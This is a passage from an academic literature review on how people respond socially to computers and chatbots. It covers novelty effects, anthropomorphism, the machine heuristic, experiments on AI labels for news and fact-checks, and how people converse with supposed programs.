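Several studies have followed people for long enough to see novelty fade. In work that Heyselaar cites, children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank within three weeks. People who talked repeatedly with the chatbot Mitsuku over a similar period gave it lower scores for intimacy, believability and likability each time. Lombard and Xu describe a study in which people let a short robot come closer than a tall one, but this difference disappeared over three weeks of repeated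 meetings.

The robot study is the most relevant of these because the response to a particular cue faded. The Mitsuku scores are harder to interpret, because someone who likes a chatbot less after three weeks may still treat it as a social actor. People also tire of human acquaintances who repeat themselves, but remain polite to them.

In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply* (Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff, 2002), 25 people who had never used a handheld computer each performed seven tasks on one of four handhelds or a smart phone, then said what they liked and disliked about it. They mentioned fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present than when it was absent. The study was small, but this result is evidence against people being polite to devices, and against novelty as the cause, since first-time users should then have been especially polite. How well they had performed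 explained their attitudes much better than whether the device was present. Perhaps seeing a device that had just frustrated them reminded people of its faults.

Johnson and Gardner (2007), in *The Media Equation and team formation*, go further and argue that experience can make people more likely to respond socially. In an earlier experiment with a colleague, they had found that flattery from a computer affected experienced users but not inexperienced ones. The experienced users tended to believe the compliments, felt better and judged the computer more favourably. Most computer users the researchers informally asked predicted the opposite, because they assumed that experienced people see a computer as a tool. Johnson and Gardner argue that practice reduces the attention a task needs, so experienced users are less likely to notice that a computer's compliment does not deserve a human response.

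They tested the idea again with 60 students in Queensland, who worked alone, in a team of people, or in a team of people and computers. The three conditions did not differ significantly across the whole sample. They then split the students by how experienced they said they were. The 32 less experienced students still showed no effect. The 28 more experienced ones enjoyed the tasks more in either kind of team, but those with a computer on their team thought less of its information and moved their answers further from its suggestions.

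Johnson and Gardner predicted that experience would matter, but they expected students to favour a computer teammate, not to turn against it. They explain the hostility with research on "black sheep", group members whom the others judge more harshly than they would an outsider. This explanation may be right, but with about nine experienced students in each condition and many measures, some of the differences could easily be due to chance. A theory that counts both favouring and rejecting a computer as social treatment is also hard to refute.

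Even so, these studies fit the novelty account badly. Heyselaar lists the earlier flattery experiment among those that found no effect, although according to Johnson and Gardner it found one in the people for whom computers were least novel. Heyselaar also classifies other technologies in questionable ways. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa counts as new in a 2020 study that found reciprocity, while robots count as familiar in a 2021 study that found no social effect, though far more people had lived with a voice assistant than with a robot. The studies listed as finding an effect also include a politeness experiment with smartphones, which were hardly new when it was published in 2018. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to measure how new a machine is to each participant before they know the result.

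### Habit or considered judgement

The replication bears differently on two explanations for "mindless" social responses. Reeves and Nass traced these automatic responses to evolution, which would make them almost impossible to lose. Nass and Moon, following Ellen Langer, attributed them to learned rules, which people can replace. If the politeness effect was large in 1994 and has since disappeared, that counts against the evolutionary explanation but not the learned one.

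The main alternative to both is that people respond socially because, on reflection, they see something human in the machine. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that three factors make people anthropomorphise. One is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to fit the thing. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) describes the other two. Sociality motivation is the need for company, which people may satisfy with objects when other people are absent. Effectance motivation is the need to understand and control one's surroundings. People may satisfy it by treating an unpredictable thing as if it had human qualities, which gives them some idea of what it will do next.

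These factors could explain why responses to desktops have changed. In 1994, a program that seemed to choose facts for its pupil and then asked for an opinion was mysterious, and a human teacher was the obvious model for understanding it. A student in 2022 had used many programs that adapt to their users, and needed no human model to predict such a program. The same factors would lead people to anthropomorphise a modern chatbot more than a desktop, since its replies are harder to predict and sound more human. However, participants in the Stanford experiments firmly denied that social rules apply to computers. Epley's factors can explain why people attribute human traits to a machine, but they less easily explain why people would be polite to a machine they believe has none.

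Distracting people should weaken a considered response but not an automatic one, so it is one way to separate judgement from habit. Eun-Ju Lee used this method in *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?* (2010). People liked a computer that flattered them more than one that made generic comments, but they were also more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answers. The suspicion disappeared when they had to do a second task at the same time, so it required attention, but liking the computer apparently did not.

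Lee's result is what Reeves and Nass would predict, because they said that people can resist responding socially only with effort. It also shows that people can succeed in resisting. A person with time to think may enjoy a compliment from a machine but give it less weight as information. Today's users may have become quicker to discount such compliments while still enjoying them.

The University of Florida's *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users’ Social Response to Emerging Technologies* describes a 2022 study in which Xu, Chen and Huang exposed participants to technologies ranging from books and televisions to smartwatches and smart speakers. They tested whether people's social responses were better explained by mindful anthropomorphism, a thoughtful and sincere belief that an object has human characteristics, or by mindless anthropomorphism, which is automatic. Mindless anthropomorphism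 explained more. The researchers take this as possible support for an evolutionary origin, but a habit that people learn in childhood would be just as automatic. Mindful and mindless responses were also highly correlated across technologies.

Lombard and Xu therefore treat the two as complementary. Someone might thank a voice assistant without thinking and later wonder whether it understands them.

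### Rules that people learn for machines

In *Building a Stronger CASA* (2020), Andrew Gambino, Jesse Fox and Rabindra Ratan suggest instead that people still respond automatically, but no longer with rules meant for humans. Li, Cai and colleagues summarise this account in *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026): people who deal with machines often and at length may gradually replace their human scripts with "human-media" ones. A script is a familiar sequence of behaviour for a certain kind of situation, such as ordering in a restaurant.

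People could have formed a new script for the situation in the politeness experiment, for example. In 1994, hardly anyone had a script for a computer asking how it had performed, so the nearest one was for a teacher asking a student. Since then, websites and apps have repeatedly asked people for star ratings. A student who has clicked through hundreds of these requests may have a script for them that doesn't involve a teacher or anyone's feelings. This would explain the Dutch result without assuming that people now think harder about computers, or that novelty produced the original effect.

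Gerritsen and colleagues suggested something similar about reciprocity. They wrote that a familiar operating system might trigger a set of expectations that people use dozens of times a day, whatever the machine or the setting, but they had not tested this.

These studies offer little direct evidence for machine scripts. Li and colleagues surveyed Chinese college students about their social anxiety, their trust in chatbots and how intelligent they thought chatbots were, and received 501 usable responses. They reasoned that frequent use teaches students to recognise a chatbot as a tool, so students judge it by its abilities. More anxious students tended to rate chatbots as more intelligent, and students who gave higher ratings trusted chatbots more. But people also trust other people they consider competent, and the researchers based their predictions partly on a model of how humans judge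 one another. The students were also surveyed only once, so the study cannot show whether their habits have changed.

In three experiments with 395 people in all, Dregger and colleagues varied the personality of conversational systems, some of which ran on large language models, and asked participants to describe them. If people simply applied human categories to machines, their ratings should fall into the dimensions that psychologists use for human personality. The ratings partly matched some of these dimensions, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. Extraversion did not emerge as a separate dimension, although the Stanford group had built programs to seem extrovert or introvert. Other dimensions were specific to machines. In the third experiment, a standard questionnaire for human personality produced no interpretable pattern.

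Changing the system's personality affected how satisfied participants were, whether they wanted to continue using it, and how strongly they felt the presence of a social partner. They were responding to social cues, but they did not seem to sort the machines into quite the same categories they use for people. Vague questions or poor imitations of personality could produce the same pattern, so this does not prove that people have separate social scripts for machines.

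### From the desktop to the chatbot

Heyselaar warns that if people's social responses to today's chatbots fade as they did for desktop computers, applications that rely on those responses may stop working within a generation. The warning depends on chatbots resembling the plain, text-only computer in the experiment.

Lombard and Xu's Media Are Social Actors paradigm, a revision of the original theory, gives a reason to doubt the resemblance. They divide social cues into primary and secondary ones. Any one primary cue, such as a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice or a humanlike shape, is enough to draw a social response. Secondary cues, such as size, motion, a machine-sounding voice or language, are weaker and may draw none. They classify language as secondary because its effect depends on how a machine uses it. A label that says "drink me" may draw more of a social response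 than one that says "drink it". Friendly, informal wording and self-reference also have more effect than cold, formal wording.

Under this scheme, the tutoring computer had only the weakest sort of language, which fits the finding that students in 2022 were not polite to it. But people in 1994 were polite to a computer that was no warmer. Lombard and Xu also say that responsiveness alone should be enough to draw a social response, and participants in both experiments believed that the tutor was adapting to them. Lombard and Xu's paradigm can fit either the failure or the original success, but it is hard to see how it predicts both. They allow for individual differences and context, which could account for the change if somebody specified them in advance.

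Under this scheme, a chatbot that speaks in a human-sounding voice has a primary cue, so people should respond to it socially even if they don't respond that way to a plain desktop. A text chatbot usually has only language, but it is the warm, first-person kind that the tutor did not use. The desktop result therefore cannot show that people have stopped responding socially to chatbots. Researchers have often argued that people were polite even to a bare text screen, so they must treat any richer machine socially. The desktop result does undermine that argument.

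Some researchers still treat the original idea as settled. Dregger and colleagues write that its "core assumption remains valid", with desktop computers as a possible exception, and cite *CASA in Action* (2026), by Xue and colleagues. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, that study applies the theory to AI agents for home fitness. Xue and colleagues combined text mining with surveys to relate features such as interactivity and sociability to users' trust, and trust to how actively they took part. This is useful for designing a fitness coach, but it does not test whether people treat the coach as a social actor. People could trust a sociable program more because they respond to its personality or because they find it easier to use, and a survey that assumes the first explanation will not rule out the second.

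A version of the politeness experiment for chatbots would also need to redefine the other party, because moving to a second computer means little when the same chatbot appears on every device. Users might instead rate a chatbot's help in the same conversation, in a new conversation with the same chatbot, or on paper for a researcher. If they are kindest in the original conversation, they are treating that conversation as the party whose feelings they want to spare. If they are equally kind in both conversations and franker on paper, they may be sparing the feelings of the chatbot as a whole, or of the company behind it. Sundar and Nass showed that people respond differently to a computer than to its programmers, but their desktop did not carry a famous company's name.

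Long use can also make people fond of a chatbot. Johnson and Gardner recall Nass and Moon's distinction between anthropomorphism and the affection people feel for a cherished object, such as a car they have named and talk to. Participants in the Stanford experiments could not have cherished a computer they had just started using, but someone who has used one chatbot every day for a year could, and may be kind to it for that reason.

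Comparing new users with long-standing ones would help to separate the explanations. If the response depends on novelty, people who have used chatbots heavily for years should be franker than beginners. If practice makes people respond without thinking, as Johnson and Gardner believe, heavy users should be politer, especially when they are distracted. And if people are learning separate scripts for machines, experienced users should grow more alike in how they treat a chatbot, and their manners with it should no longer match their manners with people.

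## The machine heuristic and what people assume about machines

People who have learned separate scripts for machines have probably also formed ideas of what machines are like. Most people expect a calculator to be exact and a vending machine to make no exceptions for a customer who is ten pence short. The machine heuristic is the tendency to apply such expectations to a machine one knows little about. For example, a reader who learns that software chose a news story may assume that the choice was impartial.

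### From a cue to a judgement

Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, wanted to explain how young people decide what to believe online, where information often has several sources. For example, a friend may pass on a newsgroup post by someone who read the information on a newspaper's website. Few people will check every source, so they rely on cues. A cue brings to mind a heuristic, a rule of judgement the person already holds, which influences their opinion of the information. A long message may trigger the rule that length implies strength, and a famous doctor's name may trigger the rule that experts are right.

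Drawing on earlier psychological research, Sundar gives three conditions for a cue to trigger a mental rule. The person must be aware of the cue when making the judgement, and the rule must come to mind easily and be relevant to the question. Even then, the person may still reason about the message. Someone who reads advice on safe sex from the American Medical Association might accept it at once because the source is expert. Another reader might reason that casual sex must be common if such experts are writing about it. People are usually unaware that they have used a rule, and say only that the message feels credible.

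"MAIN" stands for modality, agency, interactivity and navigability, four features of digital media that can supply cues. The machine heuristic comes under agency, which concerns who or what appears to be the source. Sundar argues that people who believe a machine chose a story assume the machine was "objective in its selection and free from ideological bias". A machine-like interface should encourage this assumption, and a humanlike one should weaken it.

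*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that a source label identifies a category but gives no evidence about the content. People apply what they already believe about the category before they look closely at the content. In research the paper reviews, people thought less of art and poetry after learning that a machine had made them, although they could barely tell machine work from human work.

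Sundar's evidence for the rule was a 2001 experiment with Nass, in which participants rated identical online news stories. The researchers attributed the choice of stories to news editors, other users, the participants themselves or the computer. Participants thought the stories were better when the computer had supposedly chosen them than when editors had. But Waddell (2025) points out in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* that the computer had no such advantage over the editors in credibility, liking or representativeness. The stories were most popular when attributed to other users, which Sundar explains by a "bandwagon heuristic", the rule that a story other people like must be good. Sundar proposed the machine heuristic afterwards as a probable explanation of the ratings, so the experiment cannot confirm that participants had the rule in mind.

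### Software that tailors the news

Sundar and Sampada Marathe later ran two studies in which software also selected the news, described in *Privacy top concern as users customize, personalize online experiences* (2010). The studies were about who controls a website, though researchers sometimes link them to the machine heuristic. Participants either tailored a news site themselves or used one that the system had tailored to them. Without telling them, the system changed its menu of stories to suit the interests they had shown on one earlier visit.

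"Power users", who were comfortable with technology and liked to control it, enjoyed the site more when they tailored it themselves. The less expert participants preferred the version the system tailored for them, and thought stories that matched their interests were better journalism than other stories.

In the second study, the site told participants either that it "may use" or that it "will not use" their browsing information. The promise not to use it reversed the preferences, making power users more willing to leave the tailoring to the system and leading less expert participants to prefer doing it themselves. Without the promise, power users wanted more control, while less expert participants became more cautious and explored less.

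The less expert participants in the first study may have given high ratings simply because the stories covered subjects that interested them, rather than because they trusted a machine's judgement. The tailoring was covert, so nothing on the site showed that a machine had chosen the stories, and the heuristic lacked the cue that Sundar's own first condition requires. The studies also had no human editor for comparison. They are good evidence that expertise and privacy affect how much control people want, but they do not establish that people credit machines with better judgement.

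### Booking a flight

Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, came much closer to testing the mechanism, because they measured the belief as well as its supposed effect. They recruited 160 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant used a chat agent, either human or machine, to find and buy a plane ticket, according to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*. The agent returned the flight information and asked for a credit card number, and participants reported whether they intended to give it. They also responded to five statements about dealing with machines, which measured how strongly they believed that machines are more secure and trustworthy than people.

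Participants were more willing to give their card number to a machine agent than to a human one. This difference came from people who already believed that machines are superior. Among the others, the type of agent made no difference.

Sundar and Kim did not assign participants to hold the belief, so the believers might have differed from the others in another way that made them readier to disclose. The most obvious possibility is that they were more trusting in general, but then they should also have been readier to give the number to the human agent, and they were not. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that a belief specific to machines affected their willingness to disclose. It is weaker evidence about what people do when they pay, because participants only reported an intention, and people may hesitate more before making a real payment.

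Sundar suggests that people trust a machine because they think it won't gossip or try to exploit their information. On this view, people assume the machine has no motives. A customer who would rather pay at a self-service till than hand a card to a stranger may be reasoning the same way. Sundar warns that this can be a mistake, since the people who build and run a machine may have motives, and a fraudster could disguise a phishing scam as an automated service.

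### Stereotypes for and against

The machine heuristic was originally the assumption that machines are impartial, and the airline experiment added the assumption that they are secure. Sundar (2020), *Rise of Machine Agency*, made the heuristic part of a broader framework for studying how people respond to AI. The framework has a cue route and an action route, and Penn State's *Using cues and actions to help people get along with artificial intelligence* explains both in plain terms.

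The cue route concerns superficial signs of what an AI system is or does. These include a humanlike voice, a note from Netflix about why it recommends a film, and a statement that the user is talking to a machine. Sundar says such a statement leads people to apply "all the stereotypes we hold about machines". They may think the system is accurate and precise, but also "cold and unyielding".

The action route concerns how the system works with the user. A smart speaker that asks sensible questions may earn trust by collaborating, but one that asks too many defeats the purpose of having it. This route matters a great deal for chatbots because people read a label once, whereas a long conversation keeps showing them what the chatbot can do. A user whose chatbot has just misunderstood a simple request has a better reason to doubt it than a stereotype. Clear cues should therefore matter most at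 the start, and Sundar expects people to rely on past experience and their own theories about algorithms when the cues are poor.

Adding unfavourable stereotypes makes the heuristic more realistic, because people hold both kinds. Pilots may trust an autopilot so much that they stop paying attention, an example of automation bias. Other people avoid algorithms after a bad experience, perhaps because a fabricated video fooled them or a shopping site recommended the wrong product. But the broader version is also harder to refute, because favourable stereotypes can explain why a machine label raises trust and unfavourable ones can explain why it lowers trust. To predict a result, researchers need to know which beliefs people hold and which of them the situation will bring to mind.

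### What people mean by a machine

Yang and Sundar (2024) tried to find out which beliefs people hold about machines. They asked 270 people open-ended questions and wrote questionnaire items based on the answers and their own definition of the machine heuristic. They then gave the questionnaire to 448 people and used exploratory factor analysis to find groups of items that people tended to answer alike. In a third survey, of 411 people, they checked whether the same groups appeared again.

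Yang and Sundar developed a seven-item scale that measures how strongly a person holds the machine heuristic. They also identified six sets of words that describe machines, which they named expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. They treat these as "formative" indicators, meaning that the sets together make up the general belief, much as income, education and occupation make up a person's social class. Somebody may therefore think machines are efficient without thinking they are fair.

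These surveys are the closest direct evidence on whether people expect machines to be "mechanical". People associate machines with rigidity, as the everyday word suggests, but also with expertise and fairness. None of the six sets is named for coldness, although Sundar had mentioned it in 2020. The list also includes criticisms such as "superfluous", which fit awkwardly with the paper's starting assumption that machines perform better than people.

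The surveys show what people associate with machines in general. They cannot show that people make the same associations when they use a particular machine, or that those associations change what people do. Several of the descriptions also fit modern chatbots badly. A chatbot is not very rigid if it rewords its answer on request, adopts whatever tone the user asks for, and often changes its answer when the user objects. People who apply their stereotype of machines to a chatbot may expect it to be less flexible and more exact than it is.

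### Labels on news stories

If the mechanism works as Sundar describes, changing only the label on a text should trigger it. Many researchers have tried this with news, and the results conflict. In the research that Waddell reviews, Jung and colleagues found in 2017 that both the public and journalists rated automated news higher in quality, while Melin and colleagues found in 2018 that people preferred news by humans on every measure. In Liu and Wei's 2019 study, people thought the supposedly automated news was more objective but the human author had more expertise. Wang and Huang pooled 30 experiments in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* and found that machine authorship slightly reduced credibility, the opposite of what the original heuristic predicts.

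Waddell suspected that many participants had not noticed the author. In July 2023, 820 Americans read a short article about the weather or the stock market, with the byline "Blake Campbell, reporter" or "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter". Some versions reported only figures, while others added a contentious interpretation, such as that high temperatures were evidence of climate change. Half the participants first read an instruction that told them who had written the story.

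About 98 per cent of people who had read the instruction could correctly say afterwards whether the author was a human or an algorithm, compared with no more than 53 per cent of those who had not. People rated the human's article 5.24 for credibility on average and the algorithm's 5.04 on a seven-point scale, and the difference was significant only among those who had read the instruction. Of eleven qualities, only authenticity and trustworthiness differed significantly, and the human's article scored higher on both. The label did not matter more when the topic was contentious.

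Waddell also measured agreement with the heuristic. Previous studies often assumed it was at work because ratings differed, without asking about it. Participants said how far they agreed that a story by an algorithm must be objective and free of bias. The average answer was 2.89 out of 7, so on the whole they disagreed. Agreement was slightly but not significantly higher after the algorithm's byline than after the human's, so the label did little to bring the belief to mind. Participants who agreed more found the articles a little more credible.

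An AI label also had an unfavourable effect in a sample representative of the general population. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income that looked like a page from BBC News. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also made people less interested in the policy, but did not change their support for it or their general concern about misinformation.

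Wang and colleagues expected the label to lower perceived accuracy more if they first reminded people what generative AI is and that news producers increasingly use it. Instead, perceived accuracy fell less after the reminder. This is hard to explain if the label works by triggering an unfavourable stereotype, since a reminder should bring the stereotype to mind more readily. Perhaps people found the label less suspicious once they learned that the practice was common. Waddell's instruction, which increased the preference for the human, was about the particular article rather than AI in general.

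An experiment that compares only a human label with an AI label also cannot show which of the two changed people's minds. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) added a group that saw no label. The researchers asked 505 Americans to judge the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Everyone rated comments from the same pool, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written them, others that an AI had, and others that the two had worked together.

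On average, people rated the fallacious comments 2.40 out of 5 for logical accuracy when the comments had no label, 2.53 when they believed an AI was the author, and 3.35 when they believed a human was. They rated the sound comments about the same whatever the label. People who believed a human wrote the comments, with or without AI help, also spent about three minutes less on the task. The human label made people more lenient, while the AI label barely changed their judgement. Without the unlabelled group, the same ratings would have looked like prejudice against AI.

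Some experiments may also underestimate the effect of a label because participants do not believe it. *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026), a study of people learning to program, reports that 23 of the 50 participants who received feedback under a human teaching assistant's name did not believe that a human had written it. Participants readily believed that feedback came from an AI. If nearly half of a "human" group thinks it is reading a machine's work, a comparison between the groups will understate the difference.

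### Does the difference disappear with familiarity?

Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, think that labelling a source as AI is losing its effect. In their experiment, 233 people saw a short tweet containing an accurate or an inaccurate claim, on the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Across the whole sample, ratings of credibility, objectivity, bias and accuracy did not differ significantly between the human and AI sources. People who endorsed the machine heuristic more strongly gave more favourable ratings on all four. An unplanned analysis found a difference between the two sources only among those who endorsed it most strongly. The researchers call this the "evanishing effect", and suggest that people recognise what the source is but no longer consistently prefer either kind.

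The difference appeared only among strong believers, which fits the airline experiment. It is puzzling, though, that belief in the machine heuristic was associated with better ratings across the sample and not only for the bot. A belief about machines should not improve someone's opinion of a human journalist. The belief had no such effect in the airline experiment, where believers and non-believers were equally willing to give the human agent their card number. One explanation is that people who say machines are objective also trust news more in general, or are more likely to give high marks on any questionnaire. If so, the scale measured something broader than a belief about machines.

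The sample was also too small to show that the difference has vanished. With about 116 people per source, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference just over a third of a standard deviation. Waddell's difference in credibility was about 0.15 of a standard deviation, which would take about 700 people per source to detect as reliably. Since the average effect across earlier studies is also small, most experiments of this size would find no significant difference even if people's attitudes had not changed. To show that the effect is fading, researchers would have to repeat the same experiment over several years.

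### Labels on fact-checks

People might be expected to trust a machine more when the task is to separate true from false. CU Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two large online experiments, from the US and UK during the 2020 and 2022 news cycles, in which AI fact-checkers generally reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both, and often gave more weight to the reputation of the outlet that published the story. The same label can therefore evoke different beliefs in different people, as the heuristic allows, but those beliefs may be as much about politics or the media as about machines.

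*When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the positive machine heuristic, the belief that an algorithm is more objective and precise than a human, from the negative one, the belief that it lacks human judgement. Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* describes the experiment, in which 291 American adults saw headlines in simulated social media posts. The headlines had supposedly been marked as false by either an AI or human fact-checkers. The verdict either cited contradicting evidence, pointed to suspicious wording, or came with no explanation.

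People trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally because the effects of two opposing beliefs about AI cancelled out. People who thought of the AI as objective trusted it more, while those who thought it lacked judgement trusted it less. The belief that AI lacks judgement was more likely to come to mind when the verdict rested on evidence, because people think humans are better at weighing several sources, while they see AI as good at spotting telltale wording.

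Opposing beliefs about machines may also explain the many null results on news. An experiment that only compares average trust cannot distinguish people who do not care whether the source is a machine from people whose hopes and doubts about machines cancel out. Liao and colleagues could do so because they measured both beliefs. Their explanation still rests partly on correlation, since someone who already distrusts a fact-check may afterwards say that the AI lacks judgement.

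A machine label can strengthen the machine heuristic and still lower people's opinion of the work. *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI* (Zhang, Fang and Pan, 2026) compared fact-checks by a human, an AI and the two together, with 480 participants. Both labels that mentioned AI brought the heuristic to mind more than the human label did. But people thought worse of the AI's fact-checks than of the human's, while collaboration between the two raised perceived quality.

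Zhang and colleagues report that the label affected people's opinions through the machine heuristic. The label may have brought to mind mostly unfavourable beliefs about machines. Or people may have credited the AI with a machine's strengths but still thought that checking facts needs a person, which would explain why they liked the collaboration.

### A rival to CASA or a stereotype about a kind of actor

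The machine heuristic counts against the broader reading of CASA, that people treat machines just as they treat other people. If that were true, knowing that they were dealing with a machine should make little difference, yet in the airline experiment that knowledge decided whether some people would hand over a card number. The heuristic is still compatible with the narrower claim that people apply social rules to machines, just as a customer may trust accountants with figures because he thinks they are precise and cold, and still greet them politely.

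Nass and Moon argued that a cue can trigger a social rule before a person considers whether it fits, and Sundar argues that a cue can trigger a belief about machines in the same way. In the Stanford experiment on gender, a female voice led people to credit a computer with knowledge of relationships. A machine label that leads people to credit a source with objectivity works in much the same way, except that the stereotype is about machines instead of women. On this reading, the machine heuristic is a stereotype about one kind of actor.

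But people also hold beliefs about things that are not actors. Somebody who trusts a thermometer more than a friend's guess is not stereotyping thermometers as a social group. The six sets of words in Yang and Sundar's surveys don't settle whether people's beliefs about machines are social stereotypes or beliefs about tools. A washing machine can be efficient, complex, rigid or superfluous, but people usually reserve "expert" and "fair" for someone who knows things or makes decisions. The same person may draw on both kinds of belief, and the surveys were not meant to separate them.

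Sundar thought people could respond in both ways. *The MAIN Model* also describes a social presence heuristic, triggered by humanlike cues such as a voice or a personality, which leads people to feel that they are communicating with somebody. Sundar suggests that this heuristic "may toggle with the machine heuristic", with the content determining which one helps credibility. Being machine-like should help a source that selects news, while social presence should help with emotional matters. Sundar's example is Ramona, an online chatbot that people readily confided in even with little experience of it.

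Today's chatbots give both sets of cues at once, since they often tell users in warm, first-person language that they are AI. If one heuristic switches off the other, people should see a friendlier chatbot as less objective. If both can operate together, people might find a chatbot both pleasant and impartial, and one that flatters its users would be especially persuasive.

*Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) offers a way to connect the two accounts. In the authors' view, some people may notice they are dealing with a machine and deliberately treat it as one. Others may follow a script they have learned for machines, and the machine heuristic could supply the beliefs behind that script. For example, someone who expects a booking system to be efficient and rigid will give it the date and destination without explaining why the trip matters.

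Gambino and colleagues also limit CASA to technologies that show enough social cues and that people can take for the source of a message, not just its channel. A byline identifies a machine as a source, but the reader cannot talk to that machine. Nearly all the label experiments measured what people thought of a text, whereas the Stanford group measured how people behaved towards a computer that had taught, praised or helped them. The airline experiment did include a conversation with the machine, but it measured whether people would give the agent a card number, not how they spoke to it.

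## How people talk when they believe the partner is a machine

Most of the label experiments asked people what they thought of a text. Conversations provide more direct evidence, because people's attitude to a partner affects what they write to it. In their desert survival experiment, Shechtman and Horowitz sorted what people wrote by the kind of goal it served.

### Task, communication and relationship

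Shechtman and Horowitz compare the task, communication and relationship goals of a conversation to parallel tracks on a tape, because people pursue them at the same time. One sentence can serve all three. When a colleague arranging a meeting says, "Sorry, I'm being slow, which Tuesday did you want to book?", the question helps arrange the meeting and clarifies the date, while the apology smooths over the colleague's slowness.

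The experiment focused on relationship goals. Psychologists who study how people react to each other find that this behaviour varies along two main dimensions, closeness and influence. A compliment increases closeness and a cold silence reduces it. People exert influence by giving orders or advice, and yield it by agreeing or asking for help. Hostility is also part of this behaviour, since people who trade insults are settling how they stand with each other.

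Shechtman and Horowitz expected people to pursue task and communication goals with any partner, because nobody can use a tool that misunderstands them. They asked whether people also pursue relationship goals with a program. If people respond to computers as they respond to people, they should pursue these goals just as much when they believe the partner is a program. If a program is only a tool to them, they should hardly pursue these goals at all.

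### The desert conversation

The 130 students each wrote twelve comments, one for each salvaged item, and the replies came from the same table of prepared remarks whatever the students believed about their partner. Students who thought they were writing to a program averaged 27.9 words and 71.8 seconds per comment, compared with 34.9 words and 89.0 seconds for those who thought they were writing to another student.

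Two coders then read the transcripts and guessed whether each student thought the partner was human. Nobody had told them what to look for. They were right 78.7 per cent of the time, against the 50 per cent expected by chance. Afterwards they listed the kinds of remark that had guided their guesses, and Shechtman and Horowitz built their counting scheme from that list.

The scheme had eight categories of relationship statement, including compliments, remarks about oneself ("I'm a vegetarian"), direct commands, and questions that deferred to the partner's judgement. Three more covered hostility: annoyance, sarcasm and negative feedback. Over the whole conversation, students who believed the partner was a program made 2.8 of these statements on average, and students who believed it was human made 11.9.

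Comment length alone does not explain the gap in relationship or hostile statements. Students who thought they were talking to a program wrote about 335 words each (twelve comments of 27.9 words) and made about 0.8 such statements per 100 words. Those who thought they were talking to a human wrote about 419 words each (twelve comments of 34.9 words) and made about 2.8 per 100 words. At the human group's rate, the computer group would have made about 9.5 statements in the whole conversation, not 2.8.

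Students in the computer group still made some of these statements. The standard deviation in that group was 3.5, which is larger than the average. Since nobody can make fewer than zero statements, many students must have made almost none while a few made a good many. Some evidently talked to the program somewhat as they would to a person, which may be one reason the coders guessed wrong about a fifth of the time.

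### Why people said less to the program

The students rated the supposed program and the supposed human as equally expert. On a seven-point scale, they rated the blunt partner 6.6 for assertiveness and the deferential one 4.0, and the difference was similar whether they believed the partner was a program or a person.

But they reacted to bluntness only when they thought it came from a person, giving a blunt partner more advice and commands than a deferential one. Students who had described themselves as assertive before the experiment reacted most sharply. When they met a blunt partner they believed to be human, they made nearly three hostile statements on average ("It's a frickin' book"), compared with less than one in most other conditions.

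This helps reconcile the experiment with the Stanford group's work on computer personalities, in which students readily described one program as domineering and another as timid. People can recognise a social manner in a machine without feeling any need to respond to it. Researchers will therefore find that recognition if they ask participants in a cue experiment to describe the machine, but will see little response to it in counts of what participants write.

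Some of the gap may reflect a reasonable assumption that a program could not revise its list, more than coldness. Advising such a partner to move the flashlight up would be pointless. But this does not explain the difference in friendly remarks, such as compliments and agreement, which was statistically the clearest. The students had also just met their human partners, because the experimenter had seated them back to back in pairs before sending them to separate rooms. They might have been less forthcoming with an anonymous stranger they would never see again.

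Shechtman and Horowitz suggest two processes. Habit, playfulness or the nature of language itself may lead people to make a few social remarks to any partner that converses. People may make many more to a human because they want to establish a relationship, which they have little reason to want with a program. The experiment could not test this account, but it fits the finding that participants made far fewer social remarks when they believed their partner was a program, yet still made some.

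### What people want from a conversation

Clark and colleagues interviewed nine men and eight women, with an average age of 31, about what they value in a conversation. All described their technical skills as at least intermediate. Thirteen had used a voice assistant such as Siri, though ten said they did so very infrequently.

The interviews lasted about 40 minutes. The interviewer began with conversations between people and wrote down the qualities that each participant considered important. The interviewer then mentioned conversational agents for the first time and went through the same list again. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently, then refined the themes with colleagues.

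The interviewees named much the same qualities for people and machines but meant different things by them. Trust in a friend meant being able to confide something personal, while trust in a machine meant that it kept data secure. They expected a good human listener to show interest, and a good machine to recognise their words without making them repeat themselves. They considered humour fundamental to talk between friends but a novelty in a machine, as with Siri's jokes.

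The largest difference concerned common ground, the knowledge and experiences that people build up together and can later refer to. With a machine, the interviewees saw this as personalisation, where the system should remember their preferences. One said they would be "quite upset" to think they had common ground with a computer. The interviewees still wanted the machine to understand them, but saw little reason to make an effort themselves.

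The interviewees found the idea of friendship with a machine contradictory, because people give orders to a tool, while a friend may refuse them. One suspected that people would throw out a device that refused an order. They thought machine companionship would be more valuable for isolated people than for themselves.

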